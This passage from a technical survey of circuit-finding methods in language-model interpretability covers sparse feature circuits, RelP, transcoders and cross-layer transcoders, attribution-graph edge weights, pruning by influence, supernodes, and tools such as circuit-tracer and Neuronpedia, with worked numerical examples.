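The missing part might consist of many weaker features that do the same jobs as the labelled ones, in which case the account is correct and just leaves out the small contributors. It could also include a third pathway, and the score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. One way to find out would be to lower the threshold step by step and see whether the new nodes fit into the existing groups. A score of 0.21 also doesn't mean that the circuit is a fifth of the mechanism. Contributions don't simply add up in a nonlinear model, so the next 20 nodes might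 raise the score a little or a lot. The average of more than half for about 100 nodes suggests that the score may climb steeply around this size, or that relative clauses need more nodes than the other structures. The score also depends on how one disables the remaining nodes, and researchers disagree about the right way to do that.

The 86 nodes seem to give a plausible rough picture of the strongest influences on the verb. The completeness results suggest that such features affect the model's behavior, but the diagram is not a full explanation.

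Partial circuits can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. In a procedure called SHIFT, they then switched off 55 of the 67 features in its circuit because those features looked irrelevant to profession. The classifier's accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while switching off random features made no difference.

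### Larger models

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* extended the method to Gemma 1 2B and to a harder behaviour, working out a task from examples in the prompt. The circuits contained features that detect which task the examples illustrate and features that carry out the task.

Scaling the method much further takes a lot of compute because it needs three SAEs per layer, or 240 for a model with 80 layers. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a version that needs less, with only four SAEs placed about ten layers apart. All four are on the residual stream, which is where later layers get all their input. With so few SAEs, reconstruction errors don't build up as much, and the researchers could leave out error nodes.

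They also replaced the threshold with a learned mask, which has an on–off switch for each feature. Training adjusts the switches so that the circuit matches the full model's logit difference with as few features as possible. This addresses a weakness of scoring features one at a time. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing just one changes nothing, so both get an indirect effect of zero. A threshold then discards both, and the circuit can no longer produce the answer. A learned mask has to keep one of them to match the full model.

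One of the circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. The masks beat integrated gradients on every task, though not by much on subject–verb agreement. The gap was largest on a task in which the model predicts what Python prints when a program looks up a name in a dictionary, where integrated gradients never recovered half of the model's performance. High faithfulness is less impressive here than it was for Marks and colleagues, because the masks are trained to match the model's output. A mask could in principle find features that produce the right output but that the model doesn't normally rely on. To check for this, the researchers disabled random parts of a 55-feature agreement circuit, both in the circuit alone and in the full model, and the performance of the two mostly fell together.

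Testing a prediction on the unmodified model gives better evidence. In the Python task, the circuit relied on features that detect repeated words, so if the name had appeared before, the model answered as though it were a key in the dictionary. Because these features respond to any repetition, the researchers wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value but not a key. Looking up "Ethan" should give an error, but Gemma 9B gave 66% probability to a number and only 8% to the error message.

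The less compute-intensive version shows which features the model needs at four depths, but not which layer computed them or how. If the model reads a name early and uses it only at the end, the circuit needs a feature for that name in all four SAEs, even if nothing happens to it in between. This made the circuits for the Mary and John sentences large and hard to read.

### Better gradient rules

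Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the low cost of the first-order estimate but changes how the gradient passes backwards through the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took its rules from an older method for explaining image classifiers and other networks, layer-wise relevance propagation. The rules treat some quantities as constants during the backward pass:

- the scaling factor in each normalization step
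- the attention weights
- the ratio between the output and the input of each neuron's nonlinear function

RelP also halves the credit wherever a layer multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but an ordinary gradient credits each number with the full 12, for a total of 24.

The rule for nonlinear functions gives the correct effect in the toy example. At an activation of 4 the output is 3, so the ratio is 0.75, and multiplying this by the change from 4 to 0 gives −3. But the rule can be less accurate than the ordinary gradient. If the patched activation were 3.5 instead of 0, m wouldn't change, and the ordinary gradient would correctly give zero, while RelP would give −0.375. The rule replaces the slope at the clean value with the average slope between that value and zero, so it works best when patching brings the activation close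 to zero.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from ordinary gradients and RelP with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. On the subject–verb task in Pythia-70M, using the same SAEs as Marks and colleagues, RelP needed only one backward pass to find feature circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients.

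RelP also narrowed the gap between features and neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* notes that earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations inside the layer instead, just after the nonlinear function, made circuits about 100 times smaller on the same agreement task. With RelP, about 200 of these activations were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to SAE features. Much of the contrast between 100 features and 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M may therefore be due to the choice of neurons and gradient rule.

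RelP's benefit depends on the units. It slightly improved circuits made from SAE features of MLP outputs, but not those made from features of the residual stream. On a benchmark whose units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08. RelP's rules also have to suit the model's architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested them only on single-token predictions with ready-made pairs of prompts, and leave free-form text and cases with no obvious second prompt to future work.

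## Exact linear tracing through transcoders

In 2024, Dunefsky et al. and Ge, Zhu et al. (*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*) replaced the MLP layers with transcoders to get exact edges instead of the estimates in Marks et al. In 2025, Ameisen et al. extended the method to dictionaries whose features each write to many layers.

### Why gradients through an MLP layer mislead

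Suppose an MLP neuron outputs 0 for any input up to 2, and above 2 its output rises by 1 for each unit of input. On one prompt, only one feature feeds the neuron, adding 3 to its input, so the neuron outputs 1. Removing the feature would lower the output by 1, but activation times gradient credits the feature with 3 because the slope is 1. On another prompt, the feature again adds 3, but a second feature subtracts 2. The input is now 1, where the slope is 0, so the first feature gets no credit even though its connection to the neuron hasn't changed.

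Dunefsky and colleagues give an example with SAE features on either side of an MLP layer. Patching on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate some later feature. But because the MLP layer's gradient changes with the prompt, that result doesn't establish whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature could be active elsewhere without any effect.

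### Moving the nonlinearity into the features

A transcoder computes

z = ReLU(E x + b)

TC(x) = D z + b′

Here x is the MLP layer's input, z lists the activations of all the features, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of E, determines how strongly the feature responds to x. Its decoder vector, a column of D, is what the feature adds to the output, scaled by its activation. Training minimises

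‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP layer's. The second term sums the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 24,576 per layer for GPT-2 small.

Ge and colleagues argue that transcoders help, despite containing a nonlinear function too, because that function acts on sparse, interpretable features, which are the units one wants to trace anyway. An edge can therefore stop at a feature's input, just before the nonlinear function. Most of an MLP layer's own neurons are not interpretable, so a researcher has to trace across them to connect one interpretable unit to another.

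The size of such an edge follows from the way the residual stream adds things up. Take a later feature t, with encoder vector e_t, at the same position as an earlier feature s. Before ReLU, t's input is e_t · x plus a constant, and x is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. Once a transcoder has replaced the earlier MLP layer, one of the terms in that sum is s's activation times its decoder vector, a_s d_s. So s contributes

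a_s × (d_s · e_t)

Only a_s depends on the prompt, because the product d_s · e_t is fixed once training ends. Ge and colleagues call this edge invariance. If a feature's main contributor becomes active on a new prompt, we can largely expect the feature to become active too, unless other features suppress it.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much these connections reveal by trying to work out what a GPT-2 small feature responds to without looking at any text. They picked a token on which the feature was strongly active and traced backwards. The contributions came from a semicolon feature at the same position and, through attention, from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier positions. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", so the guess was right.

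### Features that write to many layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature tends to reappear in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. One likely reason is that in many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Normalization divides the stream by its size, so older information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it.

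A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can absorb the repetition into one feature. The feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' activations there are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP output of layer ℓ as

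ŷ_ℓ = Σ D(k→ℓ) a_k, summing over layers k = 1, …, ℓ

where D(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors with which features at layer k write to layer ℓ. The reconstruction for layer 10 thus adds up what the features of layers 1 to 10 write there. A feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖², summing over layers

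sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d_i‖ × a_i), summing over all features in all layers

Here y_ℓ is the true MLP output, d_i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are hyperparameters. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts the active features. Multiplying each activation by the length of d_i prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

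Hanna and colleagues credit the cross-layer design to earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues (2024). Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for their 18-layer model. The largest had an average of 88 active features per token. Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. They estimate about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. Once trained, the same CLT can be used to trace any number of prompts.

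### The local replacement model

The first step in tracing a prompt is to replace the output of every MLP layer with the CLT's reconstruction. This alone isn't accurate enough, because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs and the errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest CLT for the 18-layer model on prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model had the same most likely token as the original only half of the time.

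The second step repairs this for one particular prompt. The researchers run the original model on the prompt, record every MLP output, and work out what the CLT would have reconstructed from the original's own activations. At each layer and position, the error is

ε = y − ŷ

They add this vector back as a constant, and it becomes an error node in the graph.

The third step is to freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their values from the original run. Freezing the attention patterns makes the attention heads linear. Normalization divides by a measure of the vector's size, which is not a linear operation. Some models first subtract a mean, but that is already linear, so only the denominator needs to be frozen. *DifFRACT* (2026) takes this approach in building the same kind of model for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026)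 describes freezing in code as detaching these quantities so that no gradient flows through them.

The result is the local replacement model. Its only remaining nonlinear functions are the ones that turn each feature's input into its activation.

On the chosen prompt, the replacement model produces the same logits as the original, apart from rounding. Both models start from the same token embeddings. If a layer receives the same vectors in both models, its attention heads produce the same output, because the replacement model uses the recorded attention patterns. The features then have their recorded activations, and the reconstruction plus the error is ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, the true MLP output. The next layer therefore also receives the same vectors in both models, and this continues up to the logits. A different prompt would need different errors and attention patterns, so the match doesn't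 carry over.

### An exact match says little about the mechanism

This match would hold even if the dictionary consisted of random numbers, because the error terms would make up for any inaccuracy in the reconstructions. Evidence that the features describe the model therefore has to come from elsewhere, for instance from how small the errors are.

Small reconstruction errors also don't show that a transcoder computes its outputs the same way the model does. Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which return the same list by quite different steps. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT could perfectly reconstruct the MLP outputs on its training text and still have learned a different function from the one the MLP layers compute, in which case it might be badly wrong on unusual text.

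CLTs can also skip steps that the model actually takes, because a feature that reads at layer 1 can write directly to layer 10. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that computes logical functions through a known circuit. The CLTs reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced circuits of several steps with sums of one-step circuits.

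Something similar may happen in real models. On the Copenhagen prompt, the graph made with per-layer transcoders shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. If the original model does work this way, the CLT graph is simpler but wrong. The toy model shows that such shortcuts can occur, but not how common they are in language models.

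Ameisen and colleagues liken the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. Interventions move the model away from that point, so they can reveal differences in mechanism between the replacement model and the original.

### The weight of an edge

In the local replacement model, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

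A(s→t) = a_s × Σ d_s(ℓ) · J(ℓ) e_t

The sum runs over the layers ℓ from s's own layer to the one before t's. The decoder vector s uses to write to layer ℓ is d_s(ℓ), and J(ℓ) is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that represents every transformation of that vector between s and t.

The formula comes from tracking what s adds to the residual stream. At layer ℓ, s adds a_s d_s(ℓ) at its own position. This vector can stay in the stream unchanged, or an attention head can copy it to a later position, multiplying it by the attention weight and the head's own fixed matrix. It may pass through several heads in a row. Each route is therefore a product with one factor per layer, and J(ℓ) is the sum of these products over all routes that end at t's layer and position, with the frozen scaling from normalization included. Finally, t's encoder vector picks out the part of the arriving vector that points in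 its direction.

An edge represents only direct influence, as in Marks and colleagues' circuits. The calculation ensures this by blocking the gradient at every MLP output. Influence through a third feature appears in the graph as a path of two edges.

For a fixed prompt, everything except a_s is constant, so doubling a_s doubles the contribution. With per-layer transcoders, each feature writes to only one layer, so the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this version on a Gemma model that takes images and text as input. The formulas in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* and in *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training CLTs and making graphs, leave out a_s, so they give the effect per unit of activation instead of the contribution on this prompt.

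The other kinds of edges need only small changes. A token embedding or an error has no activation, so its vector replaces a_s d_s(ℓ). If the target is a logit, its unembedding vector replaces e_t. For a demeaned logit, the replacement is its unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary.

Since the residual stream at t is the sum of everything written to it, t's input h_t before the activation function is the sum of its incoming edges:

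h_t = Σ A(s→t), summing over all earlier features, embeddings and errors

If the encoder also has a constant term, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders, one adds that too.

Some edges are negative, so a single edge can be larger than the total activation. Ge and colleagues studied a GPT-2 small feature that is active inside square brackets, using the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". At the token "3", a feature for an opening bracket contributed 314% of the activation, while the closing bracket after "2" lowered it. A large edge therefore doesn't mean that a feature accounts for most of the result, because other features may cancel much of its contribution.

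A feature can't compute some functions in one step because its input is a sum. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that should be active whenever two numbers add up to 5. Suppose it receives input directly from separate features for the first and second numbers. The problems 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same first numbers and the same second numbers as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature's total input over each pair of problems is the same. If its input exceeds the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also exceed it for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't equal 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

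### A small example

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and a target feature at layer 3 has the encoder vector (2, 1) and a threshold of 1. Ignore token embeddings, and assume that normalization leaves everything unchanged. The target has three inputs:

- Feature P is at the same position and has an activation of 3. It writes in the direction (0.6, 0) at layer 1 and (0.4, 0) at layer 2. Both stay in the stream, so together they arrive as (1, 0).
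- Feature Q is at an earlier position and has an activation of 2. It writes only at layer 1, in the direction (0, 1). A head in layer 2 has an attention weight of 0.5 on that position, and its matrix turns (0, 1) into (−1, 0), so what arrives is (−0.5, 0). The rest of the head's attention goes to a position that contributes nothing.
- The error node at layer 2 is the vector (0.5, −0.5), at the target's position.

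| Source | Activation | Arriving vector | Product with (2, 1) | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 3 | (1, 0) | 2 | 6 |
| Feature Q | 2 | (−0.5, 0) | −1 | −2 |
| Error node | none | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The edges add up to 4.5. This is above the threshold, so the target's activation is 4.5 as well.

If P's activation rose from 3 to 4, the target's input would rise by exactly 2, to 6.5. But if we switched P off, the input would fall to −1.5 and the target would become inactive, so its activation would drop by 4.5, not by the edge's 6. The edges therefore split up a feature's input exactly, but they don't always give the effect of removing a source on the feature's activation. This is why *DifFRACT* describes the interactions between features as linear only for a fixed set of active features.

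The error node supplies a ninth of the target's input, and this share can't be traced further back because error nodes have no incoming edges. The approximation used to affect every edge that crossed an MLP layer. Transcoders don't remove it, but they confine it to separate nodes whose size one can measure.

### Building the graph backwards

To compute the edges, one works backwards from the target logit:

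1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the attention patterns, normalization denominators, feature activations and errors.
2. Start with the target logit's unembedding vector at the last position and run one backward pass, with the gradient blocked at all the frozen parts and at the MLP outputs. This produces a vector for every layer and position.
3. Multiply each of these vectors by the decoder vectors of the features that write there, and then by the features' activations. The results are all the edges from features into the logit. Embeddings and errors work the same way.
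4. Choose one of the features, start from its encoder vector at its own layer and position, and repeat.

One backward pass finds every edge into a node. The backward passes take most of the compute, so the total compute grows in proportion to the number of active features. A 20-token prompt with 88 active features per token has about 1,760 active features, so a full graph takes about that many backward passes, plus one for each output token. If the features are spread evenly over layers and positions, roughly a quarter of all ordered pairs have the source in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier position, which makes nearly 800,000 possible edges between features. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the number of passes but quadruples the number of edges. Hanna and colleagues warn that the table of edges becomes too big to handle for long prompts, so their library lets users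 limit the number of nodes to trace back from.

To save work, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes trace only the most influential features. After the pass from the logit, they rank the features by their estimated direct and indirect influence on it. They trace back from the highest-ranked features, update the estimates and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. Until they trace back from a feature, they count it as an error because its activity is still unexplained. The ranking depends on what they have explored so far, so a feature whose influence runs mainly through unexplored features may be ranked too low at first.

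The 2024 methods reduced the work in other ways. Dunefsky and colleagues extended paths backwards one step at a time and kept only the strongest few at each step. This takes little compute, but it could miss an influence that runs through many weak paths. Ge and colleagues used a single backward pass and blocked the gradient at any feature whose score fell below a threshold, so the scores of features further back excluded influence that had passed through a discarded feature. On 20 sentences like the one about Mary and John, the resulting circuits consistently accounted for more of the logit than circuits of the same size from an ordinary pass with the weak features removed afterwards. In a linear graph, the scores of the nodes without inputs add up to the target's value, so how much each circuit explained could be measured without rerunning the model.

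Several groups have re-implemented Ameisen and colleagues' version, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, including the research organisation EleutherAI.

### The acronym, traced and tested

In the pruned graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues sorted the important features into groups called supernodes. For example, three features are active on the word "Digital" and respond to it in different cases and contexts. They form one group because only the word's initial "D" matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later features.

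The groups in the second half of the graph are "say" features, which promote particular tokens. In their labels, a dash stands for any letter. The path from "Digital" leads to "say D–", and the path from "Analytics" leads to "say –A". Both words also contribute to "say DA–", a step towards "say DAG". The features for the words are active at the words, but the model has to predict "DAG" at the end of the prompt. Attention heads carry the information to that position, where the MLP layers then amplify it. An edge from a word to a "say" feature combines both steps.

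Each group also has a direct edge to the logit. For the word features, this means attention heads copy information from the word to the last position, where it raises the "DAG" logit without passing through another MLP layer. The general acronym features add to the logit, as does a group for an "N" at the start of an acronym. The "N" group presumably helps explain why the model doesn't repeat the "N".

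"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to, which a graph with frozen attention can't show. A later update in the same series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, adds a way to decompose attention.

They then tested the graph on the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time. They set each feature in the group to the negative of its original activation, kept the attention patterns fixed, and measured the later groups and the logits. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the "say" features for its initial. "Say DA–" fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

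The test uses the same encoder vectors, decoder vectors and attention patterns as the edge formula, so where the graph has a direct edge, suppressing the source nearly has to reduce the target. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the effects further downstream as the real test, because those depend on the original MLP layers. For each group, they also chose the range of layers where the intervention reduced the logit most, so the reported effects are at the high end.

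The choice of layers matters because the intervention holds the MLP outputs fixed within its range. "Analytics" affects the logit mostly through "say" features in layers 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, the "say" features can't respond to the change, and the measured effect shrinks.

Suppressing "say –A" or "say DA–" in this way barely changed the logit. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "say –A" had little effect because its group contains only one feature, whereas "say D–" has six, and because it acts on the logit indirectly, through "say DA–". The logit did respond when they set "say –A" to minus five times its original activation. This confirms that the feature can influence the answer, but because the value is so extreme, it is weak evidence that the feature matters much at its normal strength.

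## Reducing the graph to a readable circuit

The full graph behind the acronym example is too large to read, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that graphs for short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, routinely contain 600 to 5,000 features.

An algorithm prunes the graph, and then people label and group the remaining nodes to produce a diagram with a handful of boxes. Language models have begun to take over the labelling and grouping.

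### Influence along every path

Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence along all paths to the logit. Keeping only the nodes with the strongest edges to the logit would lose the early steps of a computation, which often act on the logit only through later features.

The reduction first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value, then divides each node's incoming weights by their total so that they sum to 1. An edge of 0.75 means that the source supplies three quarters of the target's input, ignoring signs. The matrix A holds these normalized weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

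The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Multiplying A by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can go round in a loop. A node's influence is its entry in the logit's row of B. If the graph has several logits, their rows are averaged with the probabilities as weights.

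In a small example graph, the only logit gets 0.75 of its input from a feature and 0.25 from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from a token and half from a second error node.

| Node | Path to the logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | direct | 0.75 |
| First error node | direct | 0.25 |
| Token | through the feature | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Second error node | through the feature | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |

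The token has no direct edge to the logit, but it has more influence than the first error node, which does.

### Two scores for what the features explain

Ameisen and colleagues use these numbers to measure how much of a graph consists of features and tokens, and how much consists of unexplained error. Their replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the logit that starts at tokens and passes only through features. Every path traced back from the logit ends at a token or an error node, so the influences of the token and the two error nodes add up to 1. The replacement score is the token's share, 0.375.

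The completeness score looks at one step at a time. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes with their influence as weights. In the tiny graph, the logit has a weight of 1 and gets 0.75 of its input from a feature. The feature has a weight of 0.75 and gets 0.5 of its input from a token. So

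completeness = (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.64

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. The second error node supplies half of the feature's input, but the edge from the feature to the logit still counts in full. The gap widens in longer chains. If every node in a five-step chain gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

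Both scores describe the graph, not the original model, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model works the same way.

### Pruning nodes, then edges

The pruning algorithm has two steps:

1. Rank the nodes by influence, and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total.
2. Recompute the influences on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its normalized weight times the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total.

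Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand, as a compromise between preserving important paths and keeping the graph to a manageable size. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

Keeping 80% of the influence doesn't mean explaining 80% of the logit. In the tiny graph, the four influences add up to 1.75, because whatever passes from the token through the feature counts once for each of them. A better guide is the completeness score with the removed nodes counted as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for another fictional acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA":

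| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only about 0.0004 per node removed, while pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by about ten times as much per node. These figures come from a single prompt, so the right place to stop may be different for other prompts. *DifFRACT*, which traces features in an image generator, found that the same 80% threshold left larger graphs for text features than for image features, although the text graphs started out smaller. Influence was spread more evenly among the text graphs' nodes, so it took more of them to reach 80%.

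Pruning also removes the property that made the edges attractive, because a feature's remaining incoming edges no longer add up exactly to its input.

The circuit can change substantially with the pruning thresholds. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned each graph with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. On 50 short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, two pruned versions of the same graph shared on average a third of their combined edges. Parekh deliberately chose combinations that would disagree, such as few nodes with many edges and many nodes with few edges, so two researchers with similar settings should get more similar graphs. The disagreement was mostly about weak edges. The edges present in all nine versions were about a fortieth of those present in at least one, but they carried 81% of the full graph's total absolute edge weight. It therefore seems reasonable to trust the strongest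 edges in a pruned graph and to be wary of any explanation that depends on a weak one.

### What the influence score throws away

Taking absolute values removes the distinction between positive and negative contributions. Suppose the raw edges into the tiny graph's logit were +6 from the feature and −2 from the error node. The normalized edges would be 0.75 and 0.25, the same as if the error node had contributed +2. A node with high influence may therefore have raised or lowered the target token's logit, and the signed edges are needed to tell which.

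Effects that cancel are a bigger problem. A feature might add 3 to the logit through one later feature and subtract 3 through another. Switching it off would leave the logit unchanged as long as both later features stay active, yet it gets the same influence as a feature that adds 3 through each. With an 80% cut-off, nodes like this can displace nodes that do have a net effect.

Normalization similarly loses information about size. If a feature gets +10 from one source and −9 from another, its total input is only 1, and either source could switch it on or off. After normalization, the two sources get 0.53 and 0.47, the same as if they had added 10 and 9 for a total of 19.

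I would not call these mistakes in the design, though.

If the score kept the signs, the feature with the two opposing routes would score zero and disappear from the graph, along with the evidence of competing effects in the model. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero, but that would hide all inhibition. For a first pass, it is better to keep too much than too little. Their tests also suggest that influence predicts the effect of removing a feature better than direct edges do.

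### Labels and supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features by hand, using the texts that activate each one, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Features near the input usually respond to particular words, and features near the output promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

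Labels based on example texts can be wrong. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature on all 10,000 problems, and they found numerous mistakes in their labels. For instance, they had labeled one feature as a detector of sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Few other tasks can be checked this completely, so similar mistakes elsewhere would be harder to notice.

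The next step is to group related features into supernodes, such as the group of three features for the word "Digital" in the acronym graph. This is necessary partly because dictionaries split concepts into narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve.

They had no fixed rule for grouping features. Depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, they grouped features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens or had similar edges. They generally wanted the features in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. Some features fit their group only on the prompt being studied. For example, the Michael Jordan group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

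The edge from a source group S to a target group T is a weighted average over the features n in T:

edge(S → T) = Σ e(n) × w(n) / Σ e(n)

Here w(n) is the total normalized weight of the edges from S into n, and e(n) is the share of n's input that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two features. The first gets all its input from outside T, 0.6 of it from S. The second gets half its input from the first, and 0.2 from S. The edge from S to T has weight (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.47. A plain average would give 0.4, but the formula gives less weight to the second feature because it partly passes on what the first one supplies.

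The finished diagram leaves out much of the pruned graph, including necessary but dull features, such as those that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, so a completeness of 0.70 for a pruned graph is a poor guide to how complete the finished diagram is.

### Tools for tracing by hand

Most researchers outside Anthropic do this work with the *circuit-tracer* library, often through Neuronpedia, a website for browsing and sharing model features. Anthropic credits the library to two of its research fellows and the Neuronpedia version to Decode Research, which runs the site.

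A user of the library loads a model with its transcoders, enters a prompt and chooses how much node and edge influence to keep. The graph then opens in an interactive viewer. Clicking a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs and the texts that activate it most. The user can label nodes, pin the important ones to a separate diagram and merge them into supernodes. The page's URL stores the annotated circuit, so the user can share it as a link.

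The library also supports interventions. The user specifies a feature by its layer, position and index and sets a new value for it, and the library returns the new logits and feature activations. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The smallest set-up also runs on Google's free Colab service.

Neuronpedia makes a graph from a typed prompt within seconds and supplies labels written by a language model. Users need no code or hardware of their own. They had made almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025, according to Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) has since widened the choice of models with transcoders and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3, and in 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs that also trace attention.

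An attribution graph is quick to make but slow to read. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that fully annotating one takes a researcher one to two hours.

### Automating the labels

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or their edges, but neither method produced all the groupings they needed. Later attempts use more information about what each feature does.

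Birardi and Paulo test each feature on new prompts. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a feature that peaks on "is" might detect that word, or it might promote whatever comes next. A language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the same concepts, and the pipeline records where each feature peaks. One feature peaked on "is", "the" and "as", but consistently just before the word "capital", so the pipeline named it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules sort features into four roles:

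- detectors of one particular word
- detectors of a family of related words
- features that respond diffusely to a relationship
- "say" features

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone who disagrees with a label can look up the rule that produced it. However, Birardi and Paulo tuned these rules on pilot circuits and didn't test how much the results depend on the choice of rules.

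For the Dallas prompt, the pipeline put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made diagram of the same graph kept only 21 features and scored 0.70 and 0.30. Both scores depend on which features a diagram keeps, not on how it groups them, so the pipeline's higher scores aren't evidence of better grouping.

A swap test is more informative. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about 49 other states, suppressed the supernodes for the original state and amplified those from the Dallas graph, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic supernodes and for 38 with the human ones. Amplifying the most influential features regardless of their labels worked for only 6 states, and amplifying random features never worked. The automatic labels seem about as useful as human ones on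 this prompt. A swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of supernodes worked, which inflates both methods' success rates. Swaps succeeded 72.8% of the time across all pairs of states, but only 18.9% of the time when the task was to give a painter's first name.

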